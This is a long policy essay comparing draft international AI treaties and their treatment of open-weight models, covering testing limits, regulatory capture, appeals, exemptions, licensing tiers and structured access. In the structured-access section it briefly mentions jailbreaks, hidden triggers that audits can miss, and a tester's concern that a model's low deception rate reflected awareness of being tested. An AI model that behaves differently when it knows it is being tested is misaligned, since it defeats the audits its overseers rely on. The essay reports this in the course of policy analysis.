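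With open weights, the most lenient regulator decides for everybody. Scholefield and colleagues expect that the institutes will have to accept one another's test results, because each may get full access only to models developed in its own country. If one institute carelessly clears an open model, people in every other country can download it. An international ruling avoids this problem but moves the decision further from review by any court.

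### Can anyone test a model well enough?

A body ruling on AI models would depend on testing, which Scholefield and colleagues call an immature science, whereas inspectors at a chemical plant can take a sample from a tank. Small changes in a question's wording can considerably alter a model's score, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Nobody can calculate a figure for a language model equivalent to American nuclear regulators' goal for new reactors, which is less than one chance in 10,000 of core damage per year.

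The researcher Luca Righetti points out that tests that ask a model difficult questions about viruses are better at showing that it is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that can't answer the questions probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but one that can answer them may not be much help either. To justify a refusal, he suggests something closer to a medical trial, in which non-experts try the dangerous task with and without the model. The results would be far more convincing, but the trial could take months, and the developer's rivals would carry on in the meantime.

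MIRI avoids much of this by counting computation, but choosing a threshold is harder than counting. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. If experts disagree this much, a developer just above the threshold can fairly complain that it is arbitrary.

The complaint doesn't show that publishing the model would be safe. When tests can't determine whether a model is safe to publish, the ruling depends on who has to prove what, which is a political choice. An international body should admit this, since presenting a refusal as a purely scientific finding would overstate how certain the science is.

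### Who could capture the body?

Companies could readily influence the technical body, because they employ most of the people who understand frontier training and the body would have to recruit from them. They would also have a reason to lobby it, because MIRI's draft would let it add a training method to the approved list or exempt an activity that the Director-General "deemed safe", even if that activity needed a training run above the cap.

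The rivalry between the United States and China on the Council offers some protection, because an American company that wanted a favour would also need China's agreement. It offers less protection to a French or Canadian newcomer, because both Council members have leading companies at home and gain little from a new competitor.

Governments can capture a technical body too. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, and the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful. Under MIRI's rules, the United States would apparently need China's agreement to recall a Director-General. That is a real safeguard, but a Director-General who annoyed both governments would have no other members to turn to.

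ControlAI proposes to guard against regulatory capture by making the national regulators independent. China's regulators answer to the Communist Party, so China would struggle to carry out a treaty that required independence in the Western sense. Drafters would do better to require outside inspection of the regulators' work.

Scholefield and colleagues would let accredited private firms audit a company's security and management but would require public bodies to evaluate the models. This is sensible because a developer testing its own product has a conflict of interest.

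### What can a refused developer do?

Under MIRI's draft, a laboratory that was refused approval to publish a model could do very little about it. An inspector may withhold approval without giving a reason. Only governments can use the dispute procedure, so a Canadian laboratory would have to persuade Ottawa to complain. The government responsible for the refusal would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If the complaint went further, the Council would decide it, and that government would be one of the Council's two members.

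Researchers may ask the technical body to clarify or move the boundaries of restricted research, though the draft sets no deadline for a reply. A country that sabotages or bombs a data centre must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, but oddly, an inspector who blocks a training run does not have to give the developer a similar explanation.

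Scholefield and colleagues' recommendations include no appeal process either. National courts could partly fill this gap if a national regulator made the decision. In the United States, for example, the government would have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), and the First Amendment might require further safeguards. An international body would be harder to sue, because treaties usually give such bodies immunity from national courts.

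The United Nations has run into this problem. In 2001 a Security Council committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and European governments froze his assets. He had no hearing and didn't know the evidence against him. In 2008 Europe's top court struck down the European measure for that reason. The Security Council responded in 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson to review requests from people on the list. Since 2011, when the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the removal takes effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council. Governments negotiating an AI treaty could copy this arrangement, and should do so before a court forces them to.

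### Washington's order of June 2026

A recent US example of official discretion over access to AI is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Sen's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers could then volunteer to give the government up to thirty days' access to a model before its release.

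Ten days later the Commerce Department used its separate export-control powers to issue the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank strongly critical of Trump, describes the result as "de facto licensing" without explicit authority from Congress. It also objects that the White House has not published its framework.

Officials in effect decided who could use two leading models before any public rule defined what made a model too dangerous. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the officials were right, which is good evidence for requiring published criteria.

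The June order is weaker evidence about an international body. One government issued it alone, under its own law, and it concerned hosted services. Officials could reverse it within weeks, but nobody can reverse the publication of weights. MIRI's consensus rule would have stopped the United States from imposing a new policy on everyone by itself, but would still let it refuse any single training run. The people affected in June also had options that a treaty might remove. Anthropic was important enough to negotiate, and Legion, the start-up that lost access, could sue, but a small laboratory in a third country might be able to do neither.

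### Why let any body decide?

Supporters of a treaty can reply that governments regularly leave technical judgements to officials. Scholefield and colleagues note that both the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI let officials revise the computation threshold. Internationally, members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can tighten its limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The new limits bind all members, including those that voted against them.

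They can also point out that a few companies now make these decisions with less accountability than any of the drafts would provide. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its managers decided how much extra hacking risk everyone else should accept. A hospital in Ghana, for example, could not vote on the decision or appeal it, and Moonshot didn't have to publish its criteria.

Objectors can reasonably reply that a treaty body's wrongful refusal applies to every developer in every member country, whereas if one company wrongly keeps a model private, another can publish something similar. But a single company's decision to publish a dangerous model also affects the whole world. The defence therefore makes a strong case for some public body, though not for one that two governments control.

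### What would make a ruling fairer?

The table compares the two drafts with arrangements that already exist elsewhere.

| Feature | MIRI's draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Numerical limits, approved methods and access to data, but no complete list of grounds for refusing a run | "Unacceptable risk", as the institutes judge it | The OPCW's lists of chemicals |
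| Written reasons | For military action, but not for refusals | None required | The UN's published summaries of why it lists people |
| Deadlines | For governments answering complaints, but not for approvals | None for rulings | The OPCW's 12-hour limit |
| Appeal | For governments only, to the Council | None | The UN Ombudsperson |
| Wider representation | The Council may expand; every member joins the research division | A network of national institutes | The Montreal Protocol's double majority |

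*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) comes closer to a full set of institutions. It suggests a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency for standards and monitoring, and a separate mechanism for settling disputes. The proposal is an outline, so it doesn't specify whether developers could use that mechanism or only governments could.

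Publishing the criteria could let developers train their models to pass a known test, and detailed questions about weapons might help an attacker. The body could publish the abilities it tests for and the pass marks while keeping the questions secret, as examiners do. Its written reasons could also include a confidential annex, which the developer's security-cleared representatives could read and challenge.

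Approval deadlines need more care for publication than for training. The companion draft to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a training run go ahead if officials fail to respond within 30 days. That is tolerable because officials can still stop the run or lock up the finished model. If the same rule applied to publication, an overworked office that missed the deadline could allow the irreversible release of a dangerous model. It would be safer to send overdue cases automatically to an appeals panel that must rule by a short deadline of its own, and to keep the weights private until it does.

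## Which exemptions and licensing tiers answer the objections?

Who rules on models matters less if a treaty covers fewer of them. Some drafters have exempted small models, home computers and particular uses. Others have proposed licensing tiers, with stricter conditions for more powerful models. These concessions answer several objections fairly well, but nearly all the concessions concern training. MIRI's draft, Miotti's compute-cap treaty and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty have no clause expressly permitting anyone to publish weights.

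### What MIRI's draft leaves alone

| Concession | Objection it mainly answers | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| No approval for training below 10^22 FLOP | Costs to small developers and universities | Most models that researchers use are bigger |
| Up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities | Surveillance | Officials can lower the limit |
| Research on specific applications | Harm to open science | Work on general-purpose models |
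| Authorised runs for purposes such as medicine | Loss of useful AI | Whether anyone may publish the result |
| Continued use of existing models | Higher prices and loss of access | Newer open models |

The unrestricted tier for training is narrow. A model with one billion weights, trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, would just fit within it. Scher and colleagues set the limit there because models of that scale have so far seemed harmless, and would keep checking whether that remained true.

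The hardware exemption is more generous. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit of 16 H100s equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers. As long as the limit stays at that level, the exemption is a good answer to the fear that officials will inspect laptops.

The draft also permits and encourages research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and single-task robots, provided the work doesn't push general abilities towards superintelligence. The article on research in the companion draft for the book *If Anyone Builds It* has no such permission, and it restricts any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Read literally, that could cover a volunteer's method for training a model to run on a cheaper laptop, though MIRI's later draft is much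 less strict.

For purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, the treaty's technical body could authorise training above the 10^24 cap under supervision, or presume approval for runs below it. Either the United States or China could veto an authorisation.

Exemptions for specific purposes work badly with open weights. Inspectors can check that a hospital's diagnostic model is still used for diagnosis if the hospital keeps it on its own machines, but once the hospital publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model for something else, using up to the 10^23 FLOP that the draft allows. A careful technical body would probably authorise a large medical training run only if the weights stayed private, so the exemption helps carmakers and hospitals more than open developers.

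Continued use of existing models is also conditional, because the operator of a monitored facility must switch off its chips if inspectors can't verify what they are doing. Scher and colleagues describe research on verification as nascent, so the promise of continued use depends on methods that engineers have yet to develop properly. People running a downloaded model on a small private cluster would not face this problem.

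The draft has no rule on publishing models, so each government could allow it or forbid it. The closest provision is a clause on testing, which prevents governments from gaining access to models they did not train, "except when granted access by the model owner". This implies that owners may share their models, but the clause is meant to protect trade secrets. Adding a sentence that lets developers publish any model trained within the limits, unless a test has found a listed danger, could improve the draft a good deal.

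### Licences, and an institute without an exemption

ControlAI's plan would require a licence to train a model above a set level, operate a large computing facility, or build an application that makes an approved model much more capable. ControlAI would set the level by both computation and general intelligence benchmarks, so a small model that scored unusually well could need a licence even if its training used little computation.

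A regulator can license applications only if it knows who is building them. A company that sells access to a closed model has a list of customers, but a developer who publishes weights has no such list. Someone who improved the model at home would be unlikely to apply for a licence.

The plan's drafters also narrowed a separate rule, against AIs improving other AIs. In a forum discussion of *A Narrow Path*, they said the rule covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than code written by people, and so spares most ordinary software. A reader asked whether the definition still covered nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, since training finds the weights by optimisation. On that reading, it covers every open-weight language model too. The exemption protects traditional open-source software, which was not the main subject of the dispute.

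The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has one regulated tier, above a computation threshold that national AI safety institutes would choose. Scholefield and colleagues considered whether to exempt an international research institute. Several other proposals have a body of this kind:

- Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would confine training above 10^23 FLOP to a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban it for everyone above 2.5 × 10^25.
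- Miotti and a co-author proposed a multinational consortium for models above 10^24.
- Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a joint laboratory for models whose risk exceeded a "tolerable" level.

Supporters of these institutes hope they would pool resources and attract talented researchers. Scholefield and colleagues reject the exemption without giving a reason, but the rest of their treaty suggests a plausible one. The treaty would ideally cover public and private developers and both civilian and military models. A public laboratory can lose control of a dangerous system just as a company can, so exempting it from audits makes little sense. Rejecting the exemption also partly answers Howard's fear that only a privileged few will have access to powerful AI, but it doesn't help universities that hoped for lighter treatment because of their public purpose.

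An earlier version of the treaty, set out in the Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, built on "if-then commitments", which take effect only when testers find that a model has crossed an agreed line. In this case, the line was AI coming too close to a loss of human control. People who want rules tied to demonstrated danger should find this trigger easier to accept than a fixed amount of computation, though they might still dispute where to set it.

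### Schemes that drafters could borrow

#### The European Union's relief for open models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. A developer is exempt from this requirement if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

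Models that pose "systemic risk" lose this relief, and the law presumes that risk once training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Their developers, open or closed, have to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took more computation to train than MIRI would allow anyone to use, but less than the European threshold. They could keep the relief unless regulators classified them as systemic risks on other grounds.

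The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also deny the relief to models whose licences restrict commercial use or require some users to negotiate separately. Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because their licences impose extra conditions on large hosting businesses.

A developer that loses the relief can still publish. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code of practice for the Act allows for the difficulty of monitoring an open model after release. The code therefore focuses on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. Developers who follow it have to secure a model's weights only until they publish them.

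Drafters could learn from the EU's light requirements for small open developers. Nobody needs permission to publish, so the scheme largely avoids the objections about prior restraint and officials choosing which models people may see. It therefore also gives little protection. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but by then people may have copied the weights. Özcan and colleagues worry that closed models will face heavy scrutiny while equally capable open ones receive very little, which is the opposite of the unfairness open developers usually complain about.

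#### A ladder based on safety

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that how widely a developer may share a model should depend on the model's demonstrated safety. Most models would remain free to download. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, under security rules borrowed from medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Other people might use it in a sandbox, without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

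Under one proposal, AI safety institutes would define the thresholds for now, because formal international standards take too long. Its proponents don't think it requires developers to withdraw models already in circulation, many of which may count as low-risk.

The tiers answer the complaint that a ban treats harmless and dangerous models alike, and they give academics an option between a free download and no access. But a single leak from a credentialed researcher would turn a restricted release into an open one. Checking applicants and running secure systems also costs money, as acknowledged in the proposal, and large companies can afford that far more easily than a volunteer group such as EleutherAI.

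#### What Beijing was considering

Chinese scholars have proposed tiers of their own. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a roundtable of China's Supreme People's Court:

- Developers would register basic and general-purpose open technology with the government.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
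- Developers would generally not release core technology that bears on national security, or would release it only within a strictly controlled group.

By late July, a commentary account run by state television was explaining ideas similar to Chen's to the public. In August, Chen's scheme had growing support but was still a proposal. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing could stop releases whenever it liked but had not decided how to balance openness against control. Xi had called for both in a speech that July. The draft export controls of October and the registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax resemble parts of Chen's scheme but do not adopt it.

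Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would cover any model that could help someone work out how to make parts of a chemical or biological weapon, and any whose weights would let attackers find flaws in computer systems. The rule on computer flaws is too broad, because any good programming model can find some, so officials could use it to block almost any release they disliked.

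The Chinese proposals matter to treaty drafters because they suggest that Beijing might accept tiers, and a tiered treaty would need China's agreement because China publishes most of the strongest open models. The proposals do less to answer objectors in other countries. Their definition of national security includes China's own advantage, so a model could be placed in the closed tier because it was valuable rather than dangerous.

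#### Regulating big spenders

Tiers can also depend on the developer. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal for American rules that would apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeded a threshold. Officials would examine each company's overall operations, including how it protected secret methods and watched for sabotage by insiders.

A treaty could adopt this trigger to exempt universities and start-ups entirely, which would strongly answer the objection that rules entrench the leading developers. On its own, though, the trigger would be a poor way to control open weights, because a small group can download a powerful model, train it a little further and publish something dangerous without spending much.

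### One model under eight schemes

Suppose several universities want to train a model with 14 billion weights on six trillion tokens and then publish it. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about:

6 × 14 billion × 6 trillion = 5 × 10^23 FLOP

This would take a little over three weeks on 512 H100s running at half their top speed. Renting the chips at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $700,000. The model would be modest by the standards of late 2026.

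The run would use half the computation allowed under MIRI's draft and 50 times the level at which monitoring starts. The consortium's government would report it in advance and submit the code and an estimate of the computation. The technical body's staff would get supervised access to the training data, with safeguards against copying, and could refuse the run if the access was inadequate. That might be awkward if the data included patient records. American and Chinese inspectors would then come to the data centre, check that every training method was on the approved list and decide whether to give written permission. The team could make small changes during the run if the technical body had approved them beforehand, and would have to hand over copies of the model on request, including the finished one.

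If the consortium started from an existing Qwen model to save money, the same amount of training would be illegal, because the draft limits retraining of older models to 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of what the consortium needs. Universities and small countries keep up mainly by building on other people's weights, and the draft would push this consortium towards training from scratch.

Under the draft, the consortium could publish the finished model without international approval, but its own government could still forbid publication.

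| Scheme | Training the model | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | No international rule |
| Miotti's treaty | Allowed with safeguards that the home country chooses | Depends on whether those safeguards require secure weights |
| Bilge's treaty | Only inside the joint laboratory | Not the consortium's decision |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Free below the institutes' threshold; audits and a possible pause above it | No separate rule, but a security audit could prevent it |
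| *A Narrow Path* | A licence, if the model exceeds the regulator's thresholds | A safety case, if the regulator treats release as deployment |
| EU AI Act | No approval | No approval; copyright policy and training-data summary |
| *Beyond the Binary* | No approval | Probably a free download, after a risk assessment |
| Chen's tiers | No approval in the outline | Probably registration only |

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty's effect on the consortium depends on a compute threshold that nobody has chosen. If the institutes adopted the 10^24 FLOP that Robert Trager and colleagues suggest, or the 10^25 that the campaign group PauseAI prefers, the treaty would not cover the consortium. At Bilge's figure of 10^23, officials with access to the model's internals would evaluate it during training, and the consortium would also face audits of its security and management.

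In Europe the model would count as general-purpose, because the Commission's guidelines generally set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate text. Its training compute would be one-twentieth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A team with one competent lawyer could probably manage the remaining duties.

### Would objectors accept these exemptions?

No open-source organisation seems to have published a reply to these exemptions, so their likely answers have to be inferred from positions they have taken elsewhere.

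Open-source advocates would probably begin by saying that they aren't defending small models. The signatories of the July 2026 letter wanted defenders to have models comparable to those attackers use, and Hugging Face investigated its break-in with GLM 5.2, not with a billion-weight model. MIRI's free band would not meet their objection. It excludes even the typical research model, since Llama 3.1 8B took about 70 times as much computation as the band allows. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would answer most of the academic objection, but not the objections about defence or competition at the frontier.

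Thresholds also tend to tighten as training methods improve. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise them as often as every couple of months. Scher and colleagues say the hardware limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, and that officials might later restrict research into home computers that train AI efficiently. A project that was legal when a university applied for its five-year grant could become illegal by the time the chips arrive.

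For the same reason, objectors could say that an exemption's value depends on the officials who can cancel it. Under MIRI's draft, the Director-General could use the emergency power over training limits during the consortium's three-week run. Scher and colleagues recognise that overzealous officials might impose pointless restrictions and rely on a slow amendment process to prevent this. But thresholds and research boundaries can change without an amendment. Drafters could fix much of this by letting approved projects finish under the old rules unless a test of that model had found a danger. They could also require notice before any routine reduction in the limits.

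The drafters reply that wider exemptions would defeat the purpose of the treaty. AI improves through both more computation and better methods, so a treaty that limited only one would let AI keep improving through the other. Scher and colleagues also warn that if the rules covered only machine learning, researchers might race towards superintelligence using some other technique. They admit that their own definition of AI may be too broad and say it should not cover things like spellcheckers. They set the training limits low because, they say, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

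This reply is convincing about exemptions for methods, because a better training method helps everyone who learns of it. It is less convincing about the consortium, whose model would be far weaker than open models already in circulation. Requiring written permission from two foreign governments is a heavy burden for very little added safety. The drafters could raise the level at which monitoring starts, at least for approved methods, without letting anyone train near the frontier. One forum reader said ControlAI's rule against AIs improving other AIs would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. That is too pessimistic for small models, where a generous exemption would add little risk. It is about right for open models at the frontier, since an exemption big enough to satisfy Moonshot or the July signatories would permit the releases the drafters want to prevent.

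## Can structured access replace downloadable weights?

If a treaty can't exempt the strongest models, it could still allow structured access, in which people use or study a model under set conditions without receiving its weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed this as an alternative to open-sourcing risky models. Shevlane points out that a weight file is both information people can copy and a tool people can use. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers can let people use the model without letting them copy it.

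The developer needs to control who may use the model and for what, and to stop users from retraining or rebuilding it to escape those rules. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which outside companies could build on through OpenAI's service if OpenAI approved the application. He thought publishing only part of a model worked badly. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot without the code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive, but people could find substitute code online.

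### From queries to vetted downloads

| Form of access | What a user can do | What a user can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send prompts and study the answers | See what happens inside the model |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Retrain the model on data the company accepts | Choose the training method freely, or see what changed inside |
| Research service with activations | Read the model's activations, and perhaps alter them | Copy the weights, or run experiments the service doesn't support |
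| Supervised work in a secure facility | Run almost any experiment on the full model | Take the weights home, or carry on after the visit |
| Download for vetted organisations | Anything a public download allows | Lawfully share the file or use it for unapproved purposes |

The vetted download, which Özcan and colleagues propose for some frontier models, isn't structured access in Shevlane's sense, because the recipient holds the weights.

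A good research service could be nearly as useful to researchers as a download. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes one design in which researchers build their experiment on a mock model and the developer then runs it on the real one. But detailed results can reveal too much about the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues add that some combinations of weights and activations might let a user reconstruct the weights. They want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer considers a request too revealing.

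### Is it enough for safety research?

As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models in 2024 could do little more than query them. Casper and colleagues argued that this was insufficient because nobody can test every possible input, so an audit can easily miss a jailbreak or a hidden trigger.

They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. By sending queries, the auditor can only collect cases in which the model seems to treat conservatives and liberals alike. With access to the activations, the auditor can check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If nothing in the activations distinguishes conservatives from liberals, that is much better evidence that the model doesn't pander.

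Casper and colleagues also note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Outside testing of closed models has therefore depended partly on open weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least query access, because queries show how the actual system behaves and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper's argument, since hard questions can require more than the minimum access.

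Access has improved since then, but not by much. Charnock and colleagues report that some evaluators have seen models' written reasoning and had more time. But Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo was concerned that the model's low rate of deception might partly reflect its awareness that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues think full records of a company's own tests would help outsiders resolve such doubts. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide what outsiders may see, and access to models' internals remains highly limited.

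Structured access could in principle support a lot of safety research. For example, Lu and colleagues' study of why chatbots drop their helpful manner needed activations but not a private copy of the weights. Few university researchers can get that kind of access to a closed frontier model today, so a treaty that relied on existing access programmes would not answer most of the research objection.

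### Vetted access for defenders

The largest trial of vetted access has been in computer security. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

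Anthropic's staff used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that it declined to name them, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose well.

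The benefits are also hard to check. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a post for the security company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's total of 26,153 findings with its public ledger in September. The ledger listed 2,736 of them and marked only 202 as fixed. Companies have good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, so the short list doesn't mean the other findings are false. But it supports Anthropic's view that checking, reporting and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck.

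Glasswing also fell far short of the expected need. About 200 organisations had such tools in June, whereas Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need them. In April, OpenAI similarly limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

In October Anthropic opened a wider scheme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

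- Individuals and organisations can apply for defensive work, such as investigating a break-in. An individual must show government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Organisations that test systems by attacking them can get access for up to 75 people. A small firm without recognised credentials needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.
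- Teams that test systems such as power grids can get access for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

This partly fixes the problem Hugging Face had in July, when closed models' safeguards blocked its investigation of a break-in. The defensive tier covers such investigations, though Anthropic warns that the safeguards may still block some legitimate requests. But Hugging Face also wanted to keep its sensitive data on its own machines, and Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data, with exemptions for some organisations.

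### What a provider can't supply

| What a downloader has | What vetted access offers instead | Objection left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the provider | Access that the company or its government can end | Concentration of power; AI haves and have-nots |
| Private use | Use that the provider can usually monitor | Surveillance |
| A permanent copy | Access until the company retires the model | Harm to open science |
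| Freedom to build products | Internal use, with separate approval to serve customers | Protection of leading companies |
| Access without credentials | Identity checks and proof of professional work | Gatekeepers choosing who may use AI |

The most serious gap in structured access is that it doesn't give users independence, and the American order of June 2026 showed how quickly that can matter. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order came three days after Fable 5's launch and followed a published jailbreak of the model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, some Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these members included the American companies Dragos and Cisco, but that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its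 access. The agency serves close US allies, yet its access was less secure than that of anyone with a downloaded copy of GLM 5.2.

Shevlane answers the worry about power by distinguishing two meanings of "democratising" AI. Publishing the weights lets each person use a model freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it. A public body that set the rules for access could give people that collective say. He also doubts that the weak would gain most from free distribution, arguing that making handcuffs widely available wouldn't give everyone a police officer's power to arrest. This is a good reply to the claim that openness automatically spreads power. But a start-up in Nairobi may care more about access to the model than about a vote on the rules, and today's access programmes don't offer it a vote.

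Without permanent copies, medical researchers lose access to retired models, just as language researchers do. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. A third of the 172 papers citing Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that about two months after one study's measurements, ten of the fifteen models it named were no longer available on the service it had used. Dong and colleagues cite a review of 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models. The reviewers could not fully reproduce any of them, partly because some model versions had been retired.

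The limits on products are partly a policy choice. Anthropic's programme lets an approved security firm sell finished work to its customers, but doesn't yet allow a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves. A rule could require providers to serve competitors on fair terms, as regulators sometimes require of telephone networks, but providers would still see much of what their competitors were doing.

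Private use is harder to preserve. Shevlane discusses encrypting a model's weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key, which the developer could store in protected hardware. A hospital might then run the model on its own premises without being able to alter it. He thinks such local controls would be hard to enforce, because the user has the machine and plenty of time to attack it.

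Even perfect access for users would do nothing for a developer that claims a right to publish its own model.

### What a treaty would have to guarantee

None of the draft treaties gives independent researchers or defenders a right to use closed models. The preamble to MIRI's draft mentions preserving access to AI's benefits, but the draft only allows structured access, so the preamble would do very little to help a university whose application a company had rejected. The draft's inspection powers, like those in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, are for officials.

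A useful guarantee would need a place to do the work. Shevlane suggests a central hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use what. Running one copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 takes about 35 H100s, so at a rental price of $2.50 an hour each:

35 × $2.50 × 8,760 hours ≈ $770,000 a year

Five copies of each of ten such models would cost about $38 million a year, excluding staff, security and the extra chips needed for retraining. A group of rich governments could afford that, perhaps through a levy on developers. The hub would also be an attractive target for thieves, so the most dangerous models might have to stay at their developers' sites, with researchers visiting under supervision. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.

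The host government would have to promise not to shut out other members' researchers, since an order like the one in June could otherwise close the facility to most of the world. A second site in another country would make the promise easier to believe.

Admission rules matter because access programmes could entrench existing inequalities between institutions, as *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns. The paper recommends a standard protocol, and the EU's Digital Services Act offers a model. The act lets national regulators approve researchers who want data from the largest online platforms. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, and a platform that objects to a request has 15 days to ask the regulator to change it. But applicants must also be affiliated with a research organisation, so a treaty that copied the act should reserve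 some places for unaffiliated researchers, and for people from countries without a frontier developer. Evaluators would also need a minimum period of access, and the EU code's 20 business days is a reasonable start.

Researchers would need protection when their findings embarrassed a developer. Anthropic's security programme lets the company withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. That may be sensible for hacking tools, but researchers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to soften their criticism of it. A treaty could forbid developers to block publication or end access because of a finding. It could allow a short delay for details that would help an attacker, much as security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. An independent panel would have to rule on any longer delay, because a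 company could call almost any unwelcome result dangerous.
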